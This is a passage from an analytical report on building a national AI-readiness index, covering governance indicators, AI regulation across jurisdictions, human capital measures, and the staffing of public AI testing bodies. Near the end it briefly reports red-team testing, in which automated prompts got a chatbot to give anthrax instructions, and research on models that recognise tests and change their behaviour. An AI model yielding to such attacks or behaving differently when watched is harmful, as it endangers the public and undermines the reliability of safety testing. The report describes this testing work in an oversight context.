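| Rule of law | Whether people obey the rules and can trust courts, contracts and police | A company obeys a shutdown order |
| Control of corruption | Whether officials use power for private gain, or private interests capture the state | Rich AI companies can't buy a regulator |

Despite its name, regulatory quality may be the least suitable of the six Worldwide Governance Indicators for a readiness index. It concerns regulation that helps businesses grow, and commercial risk-rating firms supply more of its data than any other kind of source. A government that made AI developers delay a release until inspectors had tested the model could score lower on it.

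The data are all opinions, drawn from 14 surveys of households or firms and 21 expert assessments. Jiang and colleagues give good reasons for relying on opinions. Corruption rarely leaves a written record, people act on how they expect the police and courts to behave, and a government can't easily raise its score by passing a law that nobody applies.

To merge the sources, the World Bank team first puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a scale of 1 to 4 becomes 0.33. It then averages each source's answers within a dimension, so a survey with twenty questions on corruption counts as one source, just like a survey with two. The next step is a statistical model that treats each source as a noisy reading of something nobody can observe directly:

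*y* = α + β(*g* + ε).

Here *y* is a source's rating of a country, *g* is the country's true level of governance and ε is the source's error. The numbers α and β correct for sources that mark generously or bunch their marks together. The model also estimates how large each source's errors tend to be, and gives source *k* the weight

*w*ₖ = (1/σ²ₖ) / (1 + Σ 1/σ²),

where σ²ₖ is the variance of its errors and the sum covers every source that rates the country.

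If three sources rate a country, two with a typical error of 0.5 and one with a typical error of 1, their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The remaining 0.1 goes to the world average, which pulls the estimate slightly towards it. The 90 per cent margin of error is ±0.52, on a scale that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. If only the noisiest source rates the country, its weight is 0.5, so the estimate lies halfway between that source's rating and the world average. The margin of error grows to ±1.16. Small or isolated countries with few sources may therefore look more average than they are.

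These margins assume that sources make their errors independently. If the two better sources in the example had both relied on the same news reports, they would effectively be one source and the margin would be ±0.67. The World Bank team excludes expert assessments that openly draw on other datasets, but acknowledges that experts' judgements may still overlap. GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, a summary of the founders' earlier replies to critics, includes the counter-argument that sources may agree because they are accurate. That is possible, but the model produces the same narrow margins in both cases.

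In 2024 the margins of error were narrow enough to tell apart more than 60 per cent of all pairs of countries, ranging from 55 per cent on political stability to 69 per cent on the rule of law. Changes over time are much harder to detect. Between 2004 and 2024 about 7 per cent of countries improved by more than the margins of error, and about 6 per cent declined by more than the margins. This test is strict because it counts a change only if the margins for the two years do not overlap. Even so, indicators that show so little change in twenty years won't show whether a government has kept up with AI models that change every few months.

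Until the 2025 revision, the World Bank fixed the world average at zero each year, so a score showed only where a country stood relative to others. The new model lets the average change over time. The World Bank also converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents a hypothetical country with the worst possible rating from every global source and 100 represents one with the best. No real country can shift these end points, whereas the highest-scoring country can under min-max scaling.

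The team also added three regional surveys, dropped three sources and removed 27 political indicators. It removed the indicators mainly because they had weak links to economic outcomes, were too vague, or described things outside a government's control, such as international conflict. These criteria make sense for a measure of development, but a readiness index would need a different test of relevance, since a country's relations with its neighbours could matter a good deal in an AI emergency.

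Jiang and colleagues do not merge the six dimensions into one score. Many sources feed several dimensions, so part of the correlation between dimensions comes from shared inputs, and nobody could calculate a reliable margin of error for the total. The World Bank avoids averaging the six, as an index designer might do to get an institutional score. In the notes to its *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), it advises users to look instead at the individual indicators beneath each score.

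### The dispute over what they measure

Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, questioned whether the indicators have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure. This is a more basic concern than bias or noise. If the indicators lack construct validity, researchers and officials may be relying on "wrong data, rather than poor data", and adding more sources would not help. The World Bank's model can estimate very precisely what people think of a government even if those people are mistaken.

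Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), who created the Worldwide Governance Indicators, rejected the test that Thomas applied to them. In *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, they argued that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, so a team may propose its own. They said a critic who prefers another definition should build a rival measure and show that the results differ, which Thomas had not done.

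They also objected to judging a measure by whether it correlates with what theory predicts. For example, someone with a theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt would have to reject the World Bank's corruption indicator, which had a correlation of −0.06 with alphabetical order, and prefer a "measure" made from countries' three-letter codes, which had a correlation of 0.85. More realistically, a researcher who thought that corruption keeps countries poor would pick the measure that best tracked income, and would then find evidence for the theory.

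The circularity is a problem if researchers later use the measure to test the same theory, but it does not justify skipping validation. A team could compare corruption scores with audits of public works, or effectiveness scores with the time a state takes to issue a permit, without assuming anything about economic growth. Designers of a readiness index need such checks even more, because they use opinions about government in general as a proxy for something much narrower, such as the ability to find an escaped model and order a cloud company to shut it down.

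Opinion-based ratings of governance may also follow recent economic growth, as the political scientists Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank have argued. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), whose ratings were at issue, dispute this in *Growth and Governance*. If Kurtz and Schrank are even partly right, a country with a boom in data centre construction could score higher on institutions because its economy is growing, and the institutional pillar would partly repeat the productive one.

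Despite these problems, general capacity probably belongs in the score, because AI rules need courts and a civil service to work. Jiang and colleagues cite Rajkumar and Swaroop's finding that public health spending reduced child mortality only in countries with strong governance. If AI rules work the same way, a good AI law has little effect in a badly governed state. A designer should then multiply the marks for general capacity and AI rules, because adding them would let a good law make up for the state's inability to apply it.

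### Four questions behind one box

AI-specific indicators usually come from yes-or-no questions about whether a country has an AI law, a national strategy, a regulator or a safety institute (a public body that tests advanced models). These data are easy to collect, and language models are making collection easier. MIT researchers use such models to classify more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks and sectors they cover. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, warns that loose definitions of "AI regulation" mislead the public and create a false sense of safety. It therefore classifies rules by features such as how they are enforced and whether they govern the technology or only its uses.

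A yes on an "AI law" indicator can obscure whether a rule exists, whether it binds anyone, whether someone can enforce it, and whether it applies to the company that built the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys instruments with almost every combination of answers to these questions.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Can someone act on a breach? | Does it reach the model's developer? |
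|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the riskiest general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, the EU's AI Office | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes | Yes, a regulator | No, it covers online services |
| UAE central bank's guidance on AI | Not formally | Yes, a bank that ignores it risks its licence | No, it covers banks |
| UK AI Security Institute's testing programme | No | No | Yes, if the developer agrees |
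| Brazil's general AI bill | Only if it passes | Not yet | It would |

All five would probably count in a checklist of AI governance measures, but only the EU's would oblige a developer to do something about a dangerous model today.

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues, who work with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, a non-profit, studied how nineteen countries and the European Union govern general-purpose AI, a class of models that can do many different tasks and that covers frontier models. The sample includes France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. It leaves out the United States and China because both host frontier developers by the study's definition.

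Five researchers read the primary legal texts and recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. The 30 July 2026 snapshot contains 101 instruments with 382 provisions, along with 205 confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing in a given area. The confirmed absences are valuable because in most databases a country without a rule looks the same as one that nobody has checked.

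Whether a jurisdiction has any rules is a weak indicator, because nearly all do. Every jurisdiction except South Africa, which had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April, had a provision in at least one area. Whether the rules are binding distinguishes jurisdictions much better. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) were in binding law that was in force. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Most of the other provisions were recommendations, strategies or bills.

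Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies with some role in governing AI. Of these, 113 existed before they took on AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. The older bodies are not necessarily weaker. The study includes five financial-sector documents on AI, and although none is a statute, 15 of their 21 provisions came from a supervisor that could penalise firms for ignoring them. Banks already answer to these supervisors and have a channel for reporting problems.

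Older regulators have limited authority over AI risk. A financial supervisor, for example, has power only over banks, and its reporting rules cover only the events they were written for. An AI failure that caused no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction might not have to be reported, however serious it was.

Thirty-one of the 144 bodies were created specifically for AI. Only four of those have enforcement powers on paper, and one of the four is a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its test results. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't make a developer change or withdraw one.

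This arrangement has some merit, since companies may show an unreleased model to a friendly laboratory sooner than to a regulator that could fine them. But readiness depends on whether another agency has the legal power to act on a bad test result, and Schwab and colleagues found no such connection outside the EU.

The fewest provisions pass the last test, which is whether a rule applies to the developer. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 6 are in binding law, and 2 of those require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, but its findings include the Korean duty.) Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model has a binding duty in force to report serious incidents. Of 27 provisions on incident reporting, only 3 state both a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

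The study has limits that matter for a readiness score. It leaves out defence and national security, where a government may keep the emergency powers it would use against a runaway model, so some countries may be better prepared than they look. It records the powers bodies have on paper, not whether they use them. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which contributes to the EU's lead. The sample was not random, so the 22 per cent figure applies only to the twenty places studied.

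### What this does to document counts

The dataset contains 16 instruments with 44 provisions for the United Kingdom and 5 instruments with 16 provisions for South Korea. An index that scored countries in proportion to their number of instruments would give Korea 31 if the UK scored 100. However, Korea ranks ahead of the UK on binding duties for AI developers, which matter most for frontier risk. Its eight binding provisions include duties on developers to assess risks and evaluate models. The UK has twelve binding provisions, but all are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

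Counting only binding law would fix some of these errors and cause others. Japan has 25 provisions, none of them binding, so a count of binding laws would put it level with South Africa. But a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The UAE central bank's guidance is also formally advisory, but banks have every reason to treat it as an order. Legal form can therefore understate as well as overstate a government's real power.

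A more useful indicator would record the consequences for a company that ignores a rule, and who imposes them. Finding this out takes a lot of work. Schwab and colleagues interviewed experts on only three jurisdictions, and the Japanese and Chilean interviews each produced an example of guidance that had changed companies' behaviour without legal force. A global index would need this local knowledge for well over a hundred countries, and most index publishers would probably settle for counting rules.

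The team also scored its jurisdictions on a composite of six equally weighted groups of indicators, including economic weight, defence, and democracy and AI governance infrastructure. France ranked first with 8.15 out of 10 and Kenya last with 3.42. The ranking was a poor guide to the rules each jurisdiction had made. Brazil ranked twelfth despite having the second-largest body of binding provisions, while Japan ranked third with none. The team built the composite to show that its sample was varied, not to predict legislation.

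### Enforcement on a separate axis

*AI Regulation Map* (riadeane, 2026) describes a public website that scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, with separate scores for regulation status and enforcement level. Regulation status ranges from no engagement to comprehensive binding rules, and enforcement level ranges from rules on paper to routine audits and published penalties. A software engineer in Chile with no background in policy assigns the scores. Users can plot enforcement against regulation status to identify countries with ambitious laws and little enforcement.

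Scoring regulation and enforcement separately is a clear improvement on a single box. But the site also averages them with the breadth of policy instruments into a maturity index, which hides the gap between regulation and enforcement again. A country with 5 for regulation, 5 for breadth and 1 for enforcement gets 3.67, as does a country with 3, 4 and 4. The first country might have copied the EU's law without hiring anyone to apply it. The map also has no dimension for whether the rules reach model developers, so a country that enforces strict rules on AI in hiring could look well prepared for a model escaping its developer's control.

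A 5 represents the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time, so the standard for the top mark also changes as they do, as it does under min-max scaling. A reader can't tell from a lower score alone whether a country has gone backwards or merely fallen behind.

Claude, a language model, does the research every month, and nobody audits it. riadeane discloses this and labels countries for which little information is available. Schwab and colleagues also used Claude, for 471 of their 587 records, but a researcher checked every field against the original text. The work took five people more than seven weeks for twenty jurisdictions. A volunteer could not do the same for 196 countries every month, so data that cover every country and stay current will be unreliable, while carefully checked data will cover fewer countries and soon go out of date. The checked data are probably better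 for a readiness score, because few countries have rules on frontier developers and a mistake about any one of them matters.

### The United States

The survey leaves out the United States, the most important country to score and one of the hardest. Much of its law on frontier developers comes from the states. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Besides its reporting duty, it requires developers above a revenue threshold to publish a safety framework. The news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. In July 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require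 annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

An index that counted only national legislation would miss all three. An index that counted any law anywhere in a country would credit the United States in full but would be misleading elsewhere. In the UAE, the only binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are two rules in the data protection regulations of a single financial district, the Dubai International Financial Centre. These are very weak evidence of the whole country's readiness.

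A better test would be the share of relevant companies a law covers. Several leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a California law can reach them even though most Americans live elsewhere. The Dubai rules reach firms in one district. By this test, a designer could give California's law most of the credit due to a national one, and the Dubai rules very little.

A country's score also depends on whether the designer counts laws when they are signed or when their requirements take effect. The Illinois law, like New York's, is not yet in force, and its audits start in 2028. Counting it at signing would credit the United States with an audit system more than a year before the first audit.

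State laws are also limited. They can help a state government learn that something has gone wrong, but tracing a model across rented servers in several countries would take federal investigators and diplomats. Congress could override these laws. A fair profile would therefore score the United States highly on rules that reach developers and score its federal response separately. The reporting rules also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither law requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

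### Members of the European Union

EU members have the reverse problem, because their most important duties come from EU law. France and Germany together have fifteen provisions in the survey, but neither has a binding AI law of its own for general-purpose models. The EU AI Act applies directly in both. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must test it, assess its risks and report serious incidents wherever in the EU the model is sold. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU's rules can cover a model that SB 53 does not.

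If an indicator counts only domestic law, France gets the same mark for binding rules as South Africa, which is misleading because the EU AI Act binds France. If every member state is credited with the EU's rules, all 27 get the same mark and the indicator doesn't help rank them. Some indices also list the EU as a separate entry alongside its members, which counts the Act more than once.

The inherited mark is right for the rules themselves, since a developer has the same obligations in France as in Germany, but it is less clearly right for enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and no member state can direct it. Member states do run the authorities that supervise most AI systems in use, such as those used in hospitals or recruitment, and they would have to deal with the damage from an incident on their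 own territory. An index designer could therefore give every member state the same mark for rules on developers and score each one separately on its authorities and incident plans.

Even the shared score should be lower than the text of the Act suggests. The most detailed guidance on what developers must do is in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it, and the EU has not yet adopted a technical standard for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers to report incidents with such models "without undue delay" but sets no deadline.

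Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant instrument in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. An expert who reviewed their findings attributed this to Swiss reliance on the EU AI Act, whose rules can affect companies beyond the EU's borders. The Act may well make models safer for Swiss users. But France helps write and amend the Act and can press the AI Office to investigate a model, while Switzerland depends on the EU's interests matching its own. An index of readiness should therefore credit France, but not Switzerland, with a share of the EU's powers.

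## Human capacity: general skills and specialist public staff

Human capacity can mean three different things, and an index that confuses them will measure the wrong thing. General human capital is the health, education and work experience of the whole population. The AI workforce is everyone in the country who builds or studies AI systems, mostly for companies and universities. Specialist public staff are the people a government employs, or can call on at short notice, to test models and handle incidents.

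The data are best for general human capital and worst for specialist public staff. International agencies publish education and health figures for nearly every country. Researchers usually estimate the AI workforce from online professional profiles, job advertisements or conference author lists. These sources miss people with no public profile. They also make it hard to tell who is a specialist, since an analyst who uses a chatbot and an engineer who trains one may list the same skill. For specialist public staff, an index team has to collect figures country by country from budgets, press reports and the websites of the testing bodies.

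### The Human Capital Index Plus

The most developed measure of general human capital is the Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+). According to the World Bank's *The Human Capital Index +2026* (2026), it estimates how much human capital a child born today can expect to build up over a working life if the country's present health, schooling and job conditions continue. An earlier version counted only the human capital built up by age 18. The score is the sum of three components and can reach 325.

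| Component | What goes into it | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Adult survival from 15 to 60; share of young children whose growth is not stunted | 50 |
| Education | Expected years of preschool and school, adjusted for test results; share of young adults who complete higher education | 188 |
| Employment | Share of younger and older adults in work, with more credit for waged jobs | 87 |

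One point corresponds to about 1 per cent of expected lifetime earnings, and the weights come from research on what raises earnings. A year of school is worth 12 points if pupils learn as much as those in the best-performing systems, and proportionally fewer if they learn less. If children can expect twelve years of school but their average test score is 400 against a benchmark of 625, the country gets 92 of the 144 points available. In mid-career, a year in a waged job adds 3 points and a year out of work subtracts 1.25, because unused skills fade.

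This is the outcome-based weighting that Ravallion recommended, and it is possible because economists have plenty of data on earnings. It still leaves some discretion, since the World Bank team put the return to a year of good schooling at 9 to 12 per cent and chose 12. Choosing 9 would have cut the maximum for preschool and school from 156 points to 117.

The points compound, so the "one point, one per cent" rule holds only for small gaps. A country 200 points behind another has about a seventh of the other's earnings potential.

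The World Bank index's scores are nearly useless as a guide to frontier AI capacity. The United States scores 252, France 251 and Belarus 250, and Belarus scores higher than the United States on employment, by 60 points to 55. The three countries are clearly not equally able to test a frontier model, and the World Bank did not intend the index to measure that ability.

The score also describes a future workforce rather than the people who would respond to an incident next year, because a child born in 2025 will start work in the 2040s. Between 15 and 19 per cent of countries rely on figures for learning, stunting or higher education that are more than five years out of date. Only 13 per cent of countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have learning data less than two years old.

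General skills matter for some parts of readiness. Nurses may have to go back to paper records, and small firms have to understand a security warning before they can act on it. These skills mostly limit the damage after something has gone wrong, so they matter most to a country that imports its AI. A designer could reasonably include the HCI+ as a measure of how well a society would absorb a shock, but leave it out of any score for testing or controlling models.

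### Counting human capital once

Averaging the HCI+ with an existing AI index would count human capital twice. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, has four equally weighted parts, one of which is human capital and labour-market policy. If each index had half the weight, human capital would get 50 per cent through the HCI+ and another 12.5 per cent through the IMF index, so its real weight would be 62.5 per cent rather than the published 50 per cent.

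Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, avoids this by removing the human-capital part of the IMF index before combining the two. The result is the "Effective Cognitive Population", a population count adjusted for people's productive potential and for the conditions in which they could use AI. The formula is

*E* = *N* × *H* × (1 + *A* × *C*), with *H* = e^((*S* − 325)/100).

*N* is the population and *S* is the HCI+ score. *H* converts that score into a share of full potential. *A* is the average of the IMF's scores for digital infrastructure and for innovation and economic integration, and *C* is its score for regulation and ethics. *A* and *C* both range from 0 to 1.

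A hypothetical country of 10 million people with an HCI+ score of 252 has an *H* of 0.48. If *A* is 0.7 and *C* is 0.8, its effective population is about 7.5 million. If *C* falls to 0.2, its effective population drops to 5.5 million, because weak regulation cancels most of the benefit of good infrastructure. Shin calls multiplying *A* by *C* a planning rule. Shin also tested whether infrastructure and regulation reinforce each other in national output, and found no support for this in data from 144 countries.

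Shin compared the new count with each country's gross domestic product in 2024. Population alone accounted for 62 per cent of the variation between countries, population adjusted by the HCI+ for 85 per cent, and the full formula for 88 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the HCI+. The HCI+ also accounted for most of the large changes in ranking. Of the 89 countries that moved at least ten places from their population rank, 76 had already done so after the HCI+ adjustment. The AI part moved the typical country another two places.

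Removing the duplicate human-capital component hardly changed Shin's ranking. An alternative formula that put the IMF's component back in produced a ranking with a correlation of at least 0.999 with the main one. This is probably because the formula multiplies by population, and the gap between a country of one million and a country of one billion outweighs everything else in it. A readiness score would not normally multiply by population, so double counting could distort its ranking more.

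The link with income is harder to remove. On average, the AI term adds 9.5 per cent to a low-income country's count, 13.5 and 22 per cent in the two middle groups, and 45 per cent in a high-income country. The rank correlation between income group and the AI term is 0.85, though within each group a country near the top still has between 2.4 and 3.2 times the AI term of one near the bottom. Removing the overlapping concept left the numbers correlated because rich countries tend to have better schools, networks and regulators together. Shin acknowledges that richer countries can afford more of every input, so a good fit with GDP doesn't show that the inputs cause it.

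GDP is also the wrong outcome to check a governance readiness index against. The method is more useful than the result because designers can apply the same rule to other overlaps. For example, if an index gives institutional points for having an AI safety institute and human capacity points for the institute's staff, one organisation scores in two pillars. A government could then raise both scores with a single announcement. Recording the institute's legal powers under institutions and its staff under human capacity would avoid this double counting.

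### Staff and money at public testing bodies

The third quantity, specialist public staff, is the closest to readiness. The best-documented example is the UK's AI Security Institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, put its workforce at roughly 100 in May. One page of the institute's website counts more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. Another gives "over 30 technical staff", which looks outdated. A researcher collecting data could reasonably record either number.

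The institute's budget figures also need care because they cover different periods. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allocated it £240 million as part of research budgets that run to 2029/30. Mint's *AI oversight* gives an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Star's figure of £360 million in government backing dates from before that promise. An index that compared one country's multi-year total with another's annual budget would be badly wrong.

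The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its annual allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million by including a temporary loan from a federal technology fund.

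The think tank also estimated the cost of the centre's official tasks, assuming that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. A basic version of the centre would need $26 million a year and could run core tests on new models, but could not work AI incident response into industry standards. Carrying out every task would cost $84 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to put the centre on a legal footing, suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) set out a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which would roughly pay for the basic version.

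The centre also has a turnover problem, which funding and headcount figures don't capture. ABC News reports that the centre hired a director in April and lost that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the White House planned in October to take over management of three of the centre's senior officials. The move might give the team more influence or make unwelcome test results easier to suppress, and an indicator based on staff numbers would capture neither effect.

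Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes, according to The Star. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so its staff also include people who write guidance and build legal cases. Comparing its total staff numbers with the British institute's would therefore overstate the Office's testing capacity. An index should count testers, investigators and incident responders separately.

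Governments compete for these specialists with the companies they test. The Star reports that British staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The Institute for Progress uses $195,200 as the midpoint salary for technical staff at the American centre. Many of the British recruits gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and even $2 million is about ten times that British maximum. Some call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Turnover keeps an institute's knowledge fresh, but the institute constantly has to recruit replacements.

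Pay is only part of the difficulty of staffing government with AI specialists. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, which can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions. Counting specialists on the payroll therefore overstates readiness when some of them can't join officials' discussions of an incident.

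Frontier developers employ far more people to build models than governments employ to examine them. GovInsider reports the view that many more people are advancing AI capabilities than working to prevent catastrophic AI risk, and that public safety teams are growing more slowly than private research. But comparing a regulator's whole workforce with a developer's exaggerates the gap. Aviation authorities, for example, do not need as many engineers as aircraft makers. It would be better to compare public staff with the developers' own safety testers, or with the number of new models that need testing each year. Governments may be falling behind on the second measure even when they hire, because each new model needs its own tests.

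### Ten public specialists or 150

Suppose country D has 50,000 AI engineers, of whom ten work for the state, and country E has 2,000, of whom 150 work for the state. An index with one indicator for AI talent would put D far ahead. Adding an equally weighted indicator for public specialists cuts D's lead to 0.53 against 0.52 if each indicator is scaled linearly from zero to the higher of the two countries' figures. If each is instead scaled logarithmically from one to the higher figure, E leads by 0.85 to 0.73.

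| | Country D | Country E |
|---|---|---|
| AI engineers | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Engineers who work for the state | 10 | 150 |
| Average score, linear scale | 53 | 52 |
| Average score, logarithmic scale | 73 | 85 |

On the linear scale, D and E score almost the same, although D has 25 times as many engineers and E has 15 times as many public specialists. On the logarithmic scale, E scores clearly higher. A reader could not tell from either score that D's government would struggle to cope with the first week of a serious incident.

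It takes about five people to keep one post staffed around the clock, allowing for weekends and leave. Country D's ten specialists could cover two posts, perhaps one for tracing an escaped model and one for advising ministers, but nobody would be left to test anything. Country E could staff six posts with 30 people and still have 120 for other work. It could also check a developer's account of what went wrong, while D would largely have to accept it.

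Country D is better placed to improve than Country E. Hiring another hundred specialists would take 0.2 per cent of D's engineers, while E already employs 7.5 per cent of its own and would soon run short of candidates. D's companies and universities can also train more testers. A long-term plan should take this into account, but a readiness score measures present capacity, so it should give most of its weight to public specialists and show the wider workforce beside the score as potential.

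Engineers also differ in their skills, which a headcount doesn't measure. Many work on things like advertising or logistics. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist as well as a programmer. The British institute recruits from intelligence agencies and universities as well as technology companies. Even E's 150 might include nobody who can investigate a network intrusion.

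### Borrowed specialists

Country D's government could reply that it doesn't need specialists on the payroll because it can borrow them, as other governments already do. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports 60 research projects outside government with a total of £27 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a planned British laboratory on biological threats, and Google DeepMind will contribute expertise, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The crisis networks that Chatham House studied, which formed only after the crises had begun, also offer some support for this argument.

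Research grants work slowly. A university team with a two-year project on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is useful for understanding models, but it has no duty to respond in an emergency. Secondments are quicker, but the Institute for Progress concluded that loans of staff from other agencies and temporary assignments from outside government would not be enough for even the basic version of the American centre. Its budget for the full version sets contracts and grants at 10 per cent of staff and overhead costs, as a supplement to permanent employees. Government still needs its own staff to write contractors' briefs and judge the quality of their work.

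Company experts may also have conflicts of interest. If a model escaped from a developer in D, the people who knew it best would work for that developer and might want to play the incident down. Most of the other experts would work for its rivals and might want to play it up. The British institute dealt with one such conflict when its chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. Selling a stake is feasible for an appointment planned in advance, but much less so for 200 engineers whom a government needs within days.

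Outside specialists should still count towards a country's capacity if the government has arranged their help beforehand. In March 2026 the American centre invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). A list of interested people is a start, but a sensible indicator would count only those who have a signed agreement, any clearance they need and no disqualifying financial interest, and who have taken part in at least one exercise. Country D would probably score close to zero until it did the paperwork, which it could do in a few months.

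### Small teams with AI tools

The other reply is that AI now lets a few people do the work of many, so ten specialists might be enough. Good evidence supports part of this. The Star describes four British testers who used a program to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts and got it to give instructions for making anthrax. The same red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used frontier models in a series of internal events to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which their teams then patched.

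If AI tools help everyone equally, they don't change the ranking of D and E, because E's 150 people can use them too. But they could change whether each country has enough capacity. Suppose an incident needs the work of 60 unaided specialists and AI multiplies each person's output by ten. Country D's ten specialists could then do the work of 100, which is enough, and E's extra people would matter much less. This is a reason to set a minimum standard for public specialists rather than reward ever larger numbers.

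The multiplier will vary a great deal by task. AI can greatly speed up searching code or running thousands of test prompts, but not deciding whether to disconnect a hospital's systems or persuading a foreign government to seize a server. Even after a model has listed software flaws, someone responsible for each system has to install the fix without breaking it. The minister who announced the 400 flaws also said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight, an improvement due to organisation as much as to AI.

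Attackers and escaped models benefit from the same advances. The British institute found that recent Anthropic and OpenAI models could complete a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. Defenders therefore have less time to respond, and must use part of the capacity they gain from AI to keep up. The government's tools may also come from the company it is investigating. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's testers depend on voluntary agreements with developers for access to new models.

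It is also unclear how far a small team can trust one model's help in examining another. The British institute is studying whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would make a clean result hard to interpret no matter who ran the test. Ten people who rely on AI to review thousands of test transcripts still need time to read a sample themselves. The most direct way to measure how much a team's AI tools help would be to time the team on a simulated incident, first with the tools and then without them. The run without them would also show how the team might cope if a supplier cut off access during a real incident.

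## Productive capacity and privately owned AI capital

Companies own most of the world's AI capital, and a government that investigates AI with a supplier's tools is using capital it does not own. The compute, chips, models, energy and investment in an index's productive pillar are easier to count than a regulator's powers or a tester's skills. Interpreting the count is harder, because a government may have little control over a data centre inside its borders, and each new data centre adds to what it must oversee.

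### What the indices count

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford University's index of how active countries are in AI. The index compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight pillars, including infrastructure, economy, and policy and governance. A panel of experts chose the default weights, but users can set their own. With the default weights, the United States came first for 2023 by a wide margin, ahead of China and the United Kingdom. Smaller countries such as Singapore do better when the indicators are measured per person.

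One of the eight pillars covers responsible AI, but it relies on the number of conference papers on topics such as fairness, privacy and security. Fattorini and colleagues gave it a lower weight because the data are sparse. Compute and safety research both add to the total, so a country can make up for little of one with plenty of the other.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, provides a framework for judging how well the United States competes in AI but contains no ranking. Analysts first pick an outcome that policymakers care about, such as influence over technical standards, and then choose indicators and weights to suit it. The OECD recommends this order, but two teams could follow the framework and still rank countries differently.

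GAO took its example indicators from seven existing tools and noted which tool each came from, so its lists also show what the Vibrancy Tool counts.

| Item | Examples from Fattorini and colleagues | Further examples from GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Compute capacity, number of supercomputers | Number of data centres |
| Chips | Exports of semiconductor devices and parts | Companies that design AI chips, trade in chip-making machines |
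| Models | Notable machine learning models, foundation models | Contributions to the most downloaded models |
| Investment | Private investment, mergers, share offerings | Government spending on public compute |
| Energy | None | Capacity of the electricity grid |

Of everything in the table, only government spending on public compute is about the state's own capital.

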